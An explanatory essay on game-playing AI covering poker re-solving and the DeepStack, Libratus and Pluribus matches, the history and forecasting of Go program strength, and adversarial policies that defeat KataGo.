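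Go programs search from the current position instead of preparing for everything in advance. They can ignore how the game got there because the stones on the board contain nearly all the information that matters. In poker, the cards an opponent is likely to hold depend on how that opponent has played so far and how they would have played with other cards. Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that the best strategy for one part of the game can therefore depend on parts the players never reached.

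Suppose a program pauses before the last round of betting to work out a better strategy for the rest of the hand. The table gives the opponent's average winnings, in big blinds, under the old strategy and a possible new one.

| Opponent's hand | Old strategy | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | +3 | +5 |
| Weak | −1 | −2 |

If the program expects the opponent to have a strong hand 10% of the time, the new strategy looks better because it lowers the opponent's average result from −0.6 to −1.3. But the opponent can respond by playing differently earlier on, to reach this point with strong hands more often. If half the hands are strong, the opponent averages 1.5 against the new strategy, up from 1 against the old one.

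To prevent this, the program can give the opponent an imaginary choice with each hand between playing on against the new strategy and taking what the hand was worth under the old one. An opponent with a strong hand would play on and collect 5, while one with a weak hand would take the −1. The program would then do worse than before, so it rejects the new strategy and looks for one that doesn't make any of the opponent's hands worth more. Researchers call this safe re-solving.

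In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm compared re-solving with and without the safeguard in simplified poker games that were small enough for exact calculations, and found that neither method was always better. In one game, re-solving without the safeguard raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb/g, while safe re-solving lowered it to 10. In another, exploitability was 5.5 mbb/g with the unsafe method and 22.6 with the safe one.

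### How DeepStack and Libratus re-solve during play

Researchers in Alberta and Prague developed DeepStack, which works out a new strategy each time it has to act and then discards it. It carries only two lists from one decision to the next. The first is its own range, which gives the probability that it would hold each possible hand given how it has played. The second gives the most the opponent should be able to win with each hand they might hold.

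DeepStack updates the lists when it acts or when new cards appear. It doesn't need to change them when the opponent bets, so it never has to round an unfamiliar bet to a familiar one.

Early in a hand, searching to the end would take too long, so DeepStack usually looks ahead to the end of the current betting round and uses a neural network to estimate what happens afterwards. The network needs both players' ranges as input because the value of each hand depends on them. It gives a value for every hand each player might hold, whereas AlphaGo's value network gives one number for a position. The researchers trained one network on 10 million random situations after the fourth shared card, then used it to help solve a million situations after the third, which they used to train another network. During play, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes for its own moves and finds a strategy in under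 five seconds on one graphics card.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus. Before play, it computes a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. It mostly follows the blueprint in the first two betting rounds, where the blueprint treats every hand separately and includes many bet sizes. From the third round on, Libratus re-solves the rest of the hand in detail. If the opponent bets an amount it hasn't prepared for, it solves again with that exact amount.

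Libratus still rounded unusual bets in the early rounds, so its opponents could look for sizes that it handled badly. To counter this, each night of its match against professionals, it computed responses to three first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from the ones in its blueprint.

Re-solving made Libratus much stronger. Its blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the best program of 2016, by 8 ± 15 mbb/g, while the full program won by 63 ± 28.

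### The two heads-up matches

| | DeepStack | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November to December 2016 | January 2017 |
| Opponents | 33 professionals from 17 countries | Four specialists in heads-up no-limit |
| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 |
| Payment | C$5,000, C$2,500 and C$1,250 for the top three | $20,000 each, plus shares of $120,000 |
| Program's win rate | 486 mbb/g | 147 mbb/g |
| Standard error | About 20 mbb/g | About 40 mbb/g |

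DeepStack's result is more precise, although it comes from fewer hands, because the researchers used a method called AIVAT to remove much of the luck. If a lucky card gives the program a winning hand, AIVAT subtracts the estimated value of that luck. It also uses the program's known strategy to average over the other hands the program might have held and the other moves it might have made. Errors in these estimates add noise but don't favour either side. Without AIVAT, DeepStack's win rate was almost the same, at 492 mbb/g, but the 95% margin of error was 220 instead of 40.

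For individual players the adjustment matters much more. Martin Sturc, who did best against DeepStack, won 515 mbb/g in actual chips over 3,000 hands. After the adjustment, he had lost by 70 mbb/g, with a margin of error of 119. DeepStack's lead over each of the other ten players who completed their 3,000 hands was statistically significant. One of those ten was Phil Laak, who lost by 212 mbb/g. He and Ali Eslami had narrowly beaten Polaris in 2007.

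The weakness of the DeepStack test is its choice of opponents. The International Federation of Poker helped recruit self-described professionals, but they didn't have to specialise in heads-up play. Two of those who finished each lost about 1,000 mbb/g, more than they would have by folding every hand. Only the top three won anything, so players who fell behind had little reason to concentrate or even continue, and two-thirds of the recruits didn't complete their hands on time or at all.

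Libratus played four top specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, over 20 days. Each player's share of the $120,000 depended on how much better he did than the worst of the four, which rewarded every extra chip. None of them was risking any money, and Les said "at least I'm not losing any money", according to HPCwire's *Carnegie Mellon AI Beats Top Poker Pros*.

Libratus beat all four professionals. Its overall win rate was nearly three times the 50 mbb/g that a good professional hopes to make. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, meaning luck alone would produce a result this extreme about once in 5,000 matches. The standard error of about 40 mbb/g in the table is derived from that p-value.

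DeepStack had a higher win rate than Libratus, but it played weaker opponents, so the higher rate doesn't show that it was the better program. DeepStack was the first to beat professionals at heads-up no-limit by a statistically significant margin. Of the two matches, only the one Libratus won a few weeks later showed superhuman play by the strict definition.

### Pluribus and six players

Re-solving takes much more computation with more players. Libratus always searched to the end of the hand, which takes too long with several opponents. DeepStack's method requires solving huge numbers of situations in advance to train its networks, and this also gets harder as players are added. Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, needed a way to stop the search early that took less computation than DeepStack's.

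Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* to explain why it is difficult to stop a search before the end of the game. Suppose a program chooses its move in secret, looks one step ahead, and assumes the opponent will play the equilibrium strategy, which is to choose rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Every move then has an expected score of zero, so the program may always play rock. A real opponent would switch to paper and win every time.

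Pluribus therefore considers several ways play might continue beyond the point where its search stops. Each player can follow the blueprint or one of three altered versions: one that folds more often, one that calls more often and one that raises more often. An opponent could do better against a predictable strategy by switching to one of these versions, so the search favours a more balanced strategy. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) had introduced this approach for two players.

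Before acting, Pluribus calculates what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets don't reveal its actual hand.

Its search always restarts from the beginning of the current betting round instead of using the full safeguard described above. This accounts for how opponents might have played differently earlier in that round, which makes the strategy harder to exploit but doesn't guarantee that it's safe.

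Pluribus computed its blueprint through self-play, starting from random moves, in eight days on a single 64-core server. Renting that computing power would have cost about $144 at 2019 prices. During play, it ran on two ordinary processors with no graphics cards and took about 20 seconds per hand, around half as long as professionals usually take. The ability to stop searching early probably reduced the computation by a factor of at least 100,000, according to *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019).

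### What "superhuman" means without a guarantee

In games with more than two players, an equilibrium strategy can lose money, as in the three-player game of heads or tails. Counterfactual regret minimization may not even reach an equilibrium in these games.

The case for calling Pluribus superhuman depends entirely on its results against people. Brown and Sandholm tested it in two formats and used AIVAT in both. This statistical method reduced the effect of luck on the results about as much as playing nine times as many hands would have.

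In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five people at a time, drawn from 13 professionals who had each won at least $1 million at poker. One was Linus Loeliger, whom many considered the best in the world at six-player no-limit. The players shared $50,000 and earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand, depending on their results after an adjustment for luck. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (48 mbb/g), with a standard error of 25.

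In the second, one person played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each for $2,000, with another $2,000 for whichever of them did better. The copies couldn't team up, because Pluribus plays the same way whoever its opponents are. The copies won 32 mbb/g on average, with a standard error of 15. Elias lost by 40 mbb/g and Ferguson by 25, but Ferguson's loss was small enough that it could have been bad luck.

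The first result is a little uncertain, because two standard errors either side of 48 mbb/g gives a range from about −2 to 98. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning, and got p-values of 0.028 for the first format and 0.014 for the second. If Pluribus were no better than these players, the chance of two results this strong would be about one in 500, so luck is unlikely to explain both.

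A bigger limitation of the first format is that a player can win at a table of six without beating everyone there. Pluribus may have won most of its money from the weaker players while the best one also made a profit, and there were too few hands to tell how each person did. The results show that Pluribus was better than the average of a very strong group, and in the second format it beat two excellent players on their combined results. By the strict definition, which requires being better than the best player, the evidence is good but weaker than it was for Libratus.

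Brown said in Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* that Pluribus won about as much as elite professionals hope to win from weaker players.

### Full tables, stacks, tournaments and weak opponents

In the 2019 experiments, Pluribus never played at a full-ring table, the form of poker in which Bostrom thought people were still slightly ahead. Every player also started each hand with 100 big blinds, which made the hands easier to compare. In a normal game, the number of chips a player has changes from hand to hand, and the best strategy changes with it.

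Tournaments are harder still, because chips aren't worth a fixed amount of money. Suppose three players remain with 15 chips each, and the prizes are $750,000, $250,000 and nothing. Players usually convert chips to money with the Independent Chip Model, or ICM, in which a player's chance of finishing first equals their share of the chips. By this model, each player's position is worth $333,333. If one player eliminates another and doubles to 30 chips, that player has a two-thirds chance of first prize and is guaranteed at least second, so the position is worth

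2/3 × $750,000 + 1/3 × $250,000 = $583,333

Doubling a player's chips in this tournament multiplies their value by only 1.75, from $333,333 to $583,333. If we ignore the blinds, the player should risk everything only with at least a 57% chance of winning ($333,333/$583,333), compared with 50% in a cash game. A program trained to win as many chips as possible would therefore take too many risks.

ICM itself is only approximate. *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs* (Li and Huang, 2026) calculated the value of every position in a small three-player tournament with a $1 million prize pool, where players could only fold or bet everything. When each player had 15 chips, the best seat was worth $18,595 more than the worst, a difference ICM ignores. A strategy based on the calculated values earned about $214 more per hand than one based on ICM. That's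 a modest gain in a very simple game, and it doesn't show how a program would do in a real tournament against professionals.

The experiments also didn't test who wins the most from weak players. Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and doesn't adapt to its opponents' habits. Brown and Sandholm acknowledged that, except in small games, existing methods for exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with people. A good professional might therefore have made more money than Pluribus at a table with one very bad player. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) aimed to build programs that would stay close to equilibrium while adapting to opponents. Its experiments compared how close four learning methods came to equilibrium, and it left exploiting opponents to future work.

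### Poker programs and solvers since 2019

The Annual Computer Poker Competition ended in 2018, and companies that sell training software have since built some of the strongest programs. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes GTO Wizard AI, which, like DeepStack, combines neural networks with re-solving during play. "GTO" stands for "game theory optimal", poker players' term for equilibrium play. In 2022 the program beat Slumbot, the winner of the last competition, by 194 ± 41 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. *PokerSkill* (2026), a paper on how language models can play poker, also treats GTO Wizard AI as the state of the art.

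Libratus had beaten the 2016 champion by only 63 mbb/g. That margin isn't directly comparable with GTO Wizard AI's because the two programs faced different opponents, but GTO Wizard AI is probably at least as strong as Libratus was. It can also play with different stack sizes, against several opponents and in tournament formats, all of which Pluribus's tests left out. However, its published results come from heads-up matches against other programs, with 200 big blinds each. GTO Wizard AI still doesn't adapt to particular opponents.

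Professionals now study with programs called solvers. A player enters the shared cards, the pot and stack sizes, a few possible bets, and the range of hands that each side might hold. The solver then calculates an approximate equilibrium for the rest of the hand and shows how often to fold, call or raise with each holding. The quality of the answer depends on the accuracy of those ranges, and unsafe re-solving is risky for the same reason. If the opponent bluffs twice as often as the player assumed, the solver's advice may be wrong.

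The research programs had already settled some arguments about strategy. Cepheus almost never just calls on its first move as dealer, and Pluribus stopped making this kind of call during self-play except from the small blind, as most professionals would have advised. But Pluribus often opens a betting round with a bet after only calling in the previous one, which many players had considered a mistake.

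Card Player describes AI as both a companion and a threat to players. The calculations that help players study could also help them cheat during an online hand. Brown and Sandholm didn't release the code for Libratus or Pluribus, because people play poker for money.

### How much of "varied" is out of date

Bostrom's claim that programs were superhuman at some poker variants has held up, and the list of variants has grown. It now includes heads-up limit and heads-up no-limit, where the evidence is strong, and six-player no-limit, where it is somewhat weaker.

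His other claim, that programs were slightly below the best people at full-ring poker, is almost certainly out of date, although there seems to be no published full-ring match against professionals to prove it. When the first three players at a nine-player table fold, which happens often, the other six are in nearly the same situation as at a six-player table. A program that beats professionals at six-player tables would lose its advantage at a full-ring table only if it were surprisingly bad at the remaining decisions.

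## What the rates of improvement predicted and what happened

Bostrom wrote that if Go programs kept gaining about one dan a year, they "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". The rate was roughly right, but he overestimated how far programs still had to go, so the forecast would probably have been several years late even if they had gained exactly one dan every year.

### How fast Zen was improving

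The table shows roughly when some version of Zen first held each rank on the KGS server.

| Date | Rank |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 1 dan |
| August 2010 | 3 dan |
| June 2011 | 5 dan |
| March 2012 | 6 dan |
| January 2016 | 7 dan |
| August 2016 | 8 dan |
| September 2016 | 9 dan |

In *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!*, yoyoma (2010) counted a program as 3 dan only if it held the rank for at least 20 games. Zen rose from 3 dan by that standard to 6 dan in 19 months, a rate of 1.9 dan a year. However, the 5 and 6 dan ranks belong to Zen19D, which ran on a cluster of six PCs, so some of that gain probably came from the extra computers. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) plotted the ratings of zen19, the account that Bostrom cited, and found that it gained close to one dan a year.

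Progress then slowed sharply. When Zen19D reached 6 dan, yoyoma asked other forum members how long it would take a program to hold 7 dan consistently. Of the 27 who voted, 22 expected it within two years. It took three years and ten months, and nobody had picked the three-to-five-year option.

Zen started improving again once it had neural networks. The version that reached 8 dan had a value network, according to the forum thread *Zen19K 8d* (2016), and Zen reached 9 dan within weeks.

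Zen climbed eight ranks in about seven years, slightly faster on average than Bostrom's rate. But nearly all of the gain came before mid-2012 or during 2016.

### How far Zen had to go

Bostrom didn't show how he got a decade from a rate of one dan a year, but counting ranks gives the same figure. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) lists human ranks up to 7 dan amateur, followed by 1 to 9 dan professional. A program at 6 dan amateur in 2012 had ten ranks to climb, so at one rank a year it would have reached the top in 2022.

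This treats a professional rank as equal to an amateur one, although professional ranks are much closer together. Nick Wedd needed a single scale for the graphs in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Wedd assumed that an amateur rank is worth one handicap stone and a professional rank a third of a stone, and put a 1 dan professional at 6⅓ on the amateur scale. A 9 dan professional is eight ranks higher, at

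6⅓ + 8 × ⅓ = 9

Zen was three stones below a 9 dan professional, so at one stone a year it would have caught up in 2015. Assuming one rank a year gives a later date, because it allows a year for each professional rank, when four months would be enough at one stone a year.

Three stones is probably a little too few. Nine dan is the highest rank, so a world champion can be stronger than most people who hold it. Zen also earned its 6 dan rank in fast games, and it was about one rank weaker in slower ones. Adding one stone for each of these two reasons moves the predicted date to 2017.

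The handicap games lead to a similar estimate without relying on Zen's rank. In 2012, the best programs needed about four stones to play evenly with a top professional. Wedd counts a four-stone handicap as three and a half stones because White moves next, which is worth about half a stone. If programs had improved by one stone a year from March 2012, they would have drawn level in the autumn of 2015. The handicap estimate is uncertain by at least a stone, so the date could be off by a year or more.

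AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Extrapolating from handicap stones therefore gives nearly the right date, while extrapolating from ranks gives a date about five years too late. But the stone-based prediction was partly lucky, because programs didn't gain a stone a year between 2012 and 2015.

### Handicap games in 2014 and 2015

These are the full-board handicap games against professionals that computer-go.info lists for those two years. DolBaram, Aya and CGI were other Go programs of the time.

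| Date | Professional | Program | Stones | Program's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | Crazy Stone | 4 | 1 of 1 |
| March 2014 | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | Zen | 4 | 0 of 1 |
| March 2015 | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | DolBaram | 4 | 1 of 1 |
| March 2015 | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | Crazy Stone | 3 | 0 of 1 |
| 2015 | Miori Shimosaka, 2 dan | Zen | 3 | 0 of 1 |
| 2015 | Hajin Lee, 3 dan | Aya | 5 | 1 of 1 |
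| 2015 | Ping-Chiang Chou, 6 dan | Zen | 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 2015 | Ping-Chiang Chou, 6 dan | Zen | 5 | 1 of 1 |
| 2015 | Three professionals, 1 to 9 dan | Zen | 4 | 1 of 3 |
| 2015 | The same three | Aya | 5 | 2 of 3 |
| 2015 | The same three | CGI | 6 | 1 of 3 |
| November 2015 | Lian Xiao, 7 dan | DolBaram | 4 | 0 of 1 |
| November 2015 | Lian Xiao, 7 dan | DolBaram | 5 | 0 of 1 |
| November 2015 | Lian Xiao, 7 dan | DolBaram | 6 | 1 of 1 |

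Programs won three of the nine games with four stones, compared with seven of ten between March 2012 and March 2013. They probably hadn't got worse, since the samples are small enough for luck to explain the difference and the opponents had changed.

The results are hard to reconcile with steady improvement, though. If four stones had been a fair handicap in 2012 and programs had since gained just one stone, they should have won about 81% of their four-stone games, assuming a stone is worth about 250 Elo points. At that rate, the chance of winning three or fewer out of nine would be about one in 400. Programs also lost both of their three-stone games.

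Slow games against strong amateurs support the same conclusion. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015, without a handicap and with an hour for each side. In the same series in 2016, Zen beat another 6 dan, Lukas Krämer, 3–1.

Against a single opponent, Chun-Hsun Chou, Zen gained roughly three stones from 2009 to 2012, nothing measurable from 2012 to 2015, and about four from 2015 to 2017. Chou beat Zen in 2009 while giving it seven stones, lost in 2012 while giving it four, and won in 2015 with the same handicap. In July 2016, Zen lost to Chou with two stones and won with three. A year later it won both of their even games.

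In 2014 Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto, who had all worked on game programs at the University of Alberta, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* that Monte Carlo methods had improved Go programs rapidly at first but that progress had slowed in the previous few years. They still expected programs to match the best people eventually.

### Other forecasts

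Bostrom was one of several people who predicted when a program would beat Go champions. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, predicted that a program would play at world-champion level within ten years. Hsu was right about the date but expected the program to use the same kind of intensive search as Deep Blue. In the 2011 forum discussion that yoyoma started when Zen reached 5 dan, a member called palapiku guessed that better-than-human play was maybe ten years away.

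Just before the match against Lee, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage collected other predictions in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016). Hiroshi Yamashita, Aya's programmer, extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake people in four years. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, said in 2014 that it might take ten years. Michael Bowling, the Alberta poker researcher, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most.

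| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu | 2007 | By 2017 |
| Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 |
| palapiku | 2011 | About 2021 |
| Bostrom | 2014, from 2012 ranks | About 2022 |
| Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 |
| Bowling | 2015 | By 2020 |

Yamashita's prediction was only a year or two early. Zen had just reached 5 dan, four stones below a 9 dan professional on Wedd's scale, so counting stones would also have given four years. Coulom knew as much about Go programs as anyone, but his prediction was much less accurate. He made it after two years of slow progress, which Yamashita couldn't have known about. Repeating Yamashita's calculation in early 2015 would probably have given a later and less accurate date, as Brundage acknowledged.

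Schaeffer's view changed the most. In 2014 he found it plausible that a computer would soon beat the best Go players. Ten years earlier, he had thought this wouldn't happen in his lifetime.

These are the few forecasts that people happened to record, so they don't show what experts in general believed. Brundage made the same point about the common claim that experts had thought the victory was a decade away, since he knew of no rigorous survey of their views.

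### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo running on one machine was rated 961 Elo points above Crazy Stone, the strongest of the older programs. That is nearly four amateur ranks, at 250 points per rank. The version that ran on many machines was almost five ranks ahead. AlphaGo was therefore a single jump equal to about four or five years of progress at the old rate.

To judge whether a jump in progress is unusual, the research project AI Impacts measures how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce it. Its *Discontinuous progress in history* covers 37 technological trends and classes jumps of between ten and a hundred years as moderate and anything above that as large. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years or more in chess. The biggest, in 2008, was about four years.

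By that measure, AlphaGo's jump was about as big as the one in chess if the earlier trend was one dan a year. But from 2012 to January 2016, Zen gained only one rank, or about 0.26 a year. At that rate, AlphaGo's gain of four or five ranks would have taken 15 to 19 years, enough to count as a moderate break. The size of the break depends on whether the trend includes the years before 2012, and no starting point is obviously correct.

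Go programs had also improved unevenly before AlphaGo. In the 1990s, the winner of an annual computer tournament played young trainee professionals for prizes, receiving a large handicap that shrank as programs improved. Grace found that the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change in three others. AlphaGo improved by a similar number of stones, although a stone is much harder to gain near the top level of play.

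Brundage argued that people should be slightly less impressed by AlphaGo's leap given the resources behind it. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, whereas most earlier programs were written by one or two people or a university group. The largest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested used 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, more than any earlier Go program he knew of. Changing only the hardware moved AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. Brundage saw the comparison with Crazy Stone as one between the best results of a huge effort and a small one.

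Brundage also suggested that AlphaGo with a single GPU was only slightly stronger than Zen and Crazy Stone. DeepMind's ratings don't quite support this. Even with less time per move, the single-GPU version was rated 252 points above Crazy Stone, which predicts a score of about 81% against it. Brundage's argument is stronger for the computing power used in training and the size of the team.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, drew nearly the opposite lesson. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he granted that AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with existing AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". He concluded that steady progress in the underlying technology doesn't guarantee steady progress in what a program can do.

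Brundage and Yudkowsky disagree more about which trend matters than about what happened. Judging how good DeepMind's ideas were requires adjusting for its staff and computers, as Brundage did. But someone predicting when a program will beat the champion can't make that adjustment in advance without also predicting that a rich company will take an interest, and Zen's ranks up to the middle of 2015 gave no sign that one would.

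The improvement was also less sudden inside DeepMind, where it was extremely fast but came in several steps, and outsiders saw only the later ones. Ten months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, some of the same researchers had a network that still lost most of its games against Pachi. AlphaGo also kept improving in the five months between its matches against Fan and Lee.

### How much came from hardware

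In a 2013 study, Grace tried to separate the effects of faster computers from those of better algorithms. Grace found that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, and chess programs about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. In both games, hardware seemed to account for roughly half of the progress.

For Go, this estimate came from experiments in which programs played with different amounts of computation. Each doubling of computation added about 100 Elo points, though the gain shrank as the total increased. A program typically won about 65% of its games against a copy of itself with half the computing power.

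In one of these experiments, in 2008, researchers matched MoGo, then among the best Go programs, with a weaker one called FatMan. To make the two about equally strong at the start, they gave MoGo 64 playouts per move and FatMan 1,024. MoGo's better algorithms therefore helped it about as much as a 16-fold increase in playouts, or four doublings.

The estimate of one half is rough. If processors double in power every two years and each doubling adds 100 points, hardware contributes 50 points a year. That is a fifth of a stone if a stone is worth 250 points, as it was for strong programs in DeepMind's tests. The share would be larger at lower ranks, where a stone is worth fewer points. Programmers also increased their computing power faster than this by linking many machines.

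It may not be possible to divide the credit neatly between hardware and algorithms, because some gains in Go came from new algorithms that could use hardware the older ones could not. From about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs because the programs had no good way to use them. Monte Carlo tree search changed that in 2006. Later, neural networks made good use of graphics cards, which the older programs had hardly needed.

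### From beginner to champion

Go programs took much longer to cross the whole range of human ability than to close the last few handicap stones. The first program dates from 1968. By 1987 programs were probably better than human beginners, although Grace relied on informed guesses for this period because programs rarely played in human tournaments. If AlphaGo's win over Ke in 2017 is the end point, programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman.

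This is about what a gain of one stone a year would produce. A beginner at 30 kyu is 38 stones below a 9 dan professional on Wedd's scale. The last three stones, from 6 dan amateur upward, are only 8% of that distance. Three stones is a large gap to strong amateurs, so a program that reaches their level may look to them far from the champion even though it has already come most of the way from beginner.

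Poker programs didn't have ratings against people of every standard, so nobody can say when they passed beginners. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, wrote that poker programs seemed to have progressed in much the same way as chess and Go programs but gave no dates. Loki was better than most people on a play-money server in the late 1990s, and Libratus beat specialists in 2017. That suggests programs took around two decades to cross most of the range of human skill, but the two programs played different forms of poker.

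The last part of the range is easier to measure in poker. In heads-up no-limit, Claudico lost to professionals by 91 mbb/g in 2015, and Libratus beat them by 147 mbb/g in January 2017. That is an improvement of 238 mbb/g in less than two years, nearly five times the margin a good professional hopes to win by. In heads-up limit, Polaris was roughly level with professionals in 2007 and 2008, and Cepheus was almost perfect by 2015.

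Grace used computers' slow progress through the range of human ability in chess and Go to suggest that more general AI might also take a long time to get from the ability of the least skilled workers to that of AI researchers. She also gave reasons to doubt this, such as that progress in board games may have come mostly from hardware, while general AI may depend more on algorithms or data. Another reason for caution is that Go and poker programs went from strong player to champion much faster than an average over the whole range would suggest.

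### Why percentages are harder to extrapolate

An Elo rating can keep rising as long as new versions of a program keep beating earlier ones, and a 200-point gap predicts the same score at any level. But a percentage can't go above 100, and gains of the same size become harder as it gets close.

Watson's precision when it attempted 70% of clues rose from about 70% at the end of 2008 to about 85% in 2010. Another 15-point gain was unlikely because it would have required perfect precision. The share of wrong answers fell from about 30% to about 15%, and halving it again would have raised precision only to about 92.5%. Steadily halving the error rate therefore looks like a slowdown when measured by precision. Grace pointed out that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other measure.

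In FreeCell, the rate of improvement could not have continued for even one more year. GA-FreeCell solved 98.4% of the Microsoft deals in 2011, and Policy-FreeCell solved 99.7% in 2012. An equal gain in 2013 would have raised the share of deals solved to about 101%.

Counting failures avoids this absurdity. Excluding the one impossible deal, the number of failures fell from 524 to 111. But this count also has a limit, zero, which hobbyists' programs had reached years earlier. Once every good solver scores zero, the count can't show which is better or how fast they are improving. A forecast about FreeCell would need a measure that can still improve, such as the time per deal or the length of the solutions.

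### How far ahead a rating trend is useful

Even with a good rating scale, a forecaster must choose which rate of improvement to extrapolate. Suppose that Go programs were four stones behind the champions in March 2012. They would have caught up in 2014 at the rate of the previous 19 months (1.9 stones a year), in 2016 at the long-run average of one stone a year, and in 2027 at the rate of the following four years.

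The long-run average did best because it already included earlier spurts and pauses. It was a reasonable basis for expecting programs to overtake champions at some point in the 2010s, but not for predicting the year or how it would happen. The most recent data would have been misleading. In the summer of 2015, the best programs still needed about four stones and had gained less than one in three years. A forecaster who trusted that trend would have expected champions to keep winning for at least 12 more years, but Lee lost to AlphaGo the following March.

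## Attacks that defeat the strongest Go programs, 2022 to 2026

KataGo is a free Go program far stronger than any professional. About three years after its release, a much weaker program began beating it nearly every time. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes how Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained the weaker program.

### Training a program only to beat KataGo

KataGo learned through self-play. Wang and colleagues instead trained their attacking program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. They trained it only on the attacker's moves, because they wanted it to beat KataGo, not imitate it. They could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but they didn't use the network's internal weights.

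They also changed how the attacking program searches. A Go program normally looks ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves the way it does. When the attacking program reaches KataGo's turn in its search, it instead runs KataGo's network and picks a move at random according to the network's probabilities. Suppose a trap fails if the opponent answers an obvious threat. An ordinary search would assume that the opponent answers, and reject the trap. But if KataGo's network gives the answer a probability of only 5%, the trap works in 95% of the simulated games, so the attacking program will set it. The program used KataGo's network this way in both training and real games.

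An attacking program that starts with random weights would lose every game to the full KataGo. The researchers therefore started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it began to win. They then increased KataGo's search, which is measured in visits, the positions it examines before choosing a move. They raised it from one visit per move, at which KataGo plays from its network alone without searching, to 131,072.

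The first attack exploited the way a game ends. The attacking program secured one corner and scattered a few stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. When KataGo passed, the attacking program passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in use, an area with enemy stones in it doesn't count as territory, so the attacking program won. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search.

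KataGo had trained under these rules and was set to use them, so the weakness was more than a technicality, even though two people would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. In 250 test games, when KataGo was one pass away from losing by 86 points, its network predicted on average that it would win by about 135. The weakness was easy to fix with a small amount of search, or with a patch that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The patched version won all 1,000 of its test games.

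### The ring that looks safe

Wang and colleagues then trained a second program against the patched KataGo, and it found a much more serious weakness. The attacking program starts by placing a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join into a ring. The attacking program slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, then captures it by filling the last empty points next to it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

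In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The attacking program began building the inner group at move 20, started to encircle the ring at move 74 and closed the trap at move 189. Until then, KataGo could have escaped in simple ways that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In such games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% most of the time and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

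The attacking program used 600 visits per move in these tests:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Attacking program's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patched | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,007 of 1,052 |
| 4,096 | Original | 973 of 1,000 |
| 1 million | Original | 41 of 50 |
| 10 million | Original | 36 of 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already better than any person at 128 visits per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helped, since the fall in the attack's win rate from 97% to 72% is too large to be luck, but it didn't solve the problem. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, each at the last point where it could still have won. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

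David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suggests that the network may estimate a group's safety by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. If the stones form a ring, the information can go round more than once, so the network may count the same empty points several times. This explanation is unproven, but it fits an experiment in which the researchers changed a single stone to break a ring. The change hardly affected the real position, but many versions of KataGo evaluated it very differently. Rings are also rare in normal games, so self-play gives a program little practice with them.

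### A weak player that beats a strong one

Training the attacking program took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but the attacker was still weak at Go. A novice on the research team beat it. In a month on the KGS server, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, which must have weakened its play a little, though the researchers doubted that it would have won many more games with a better model of human players.

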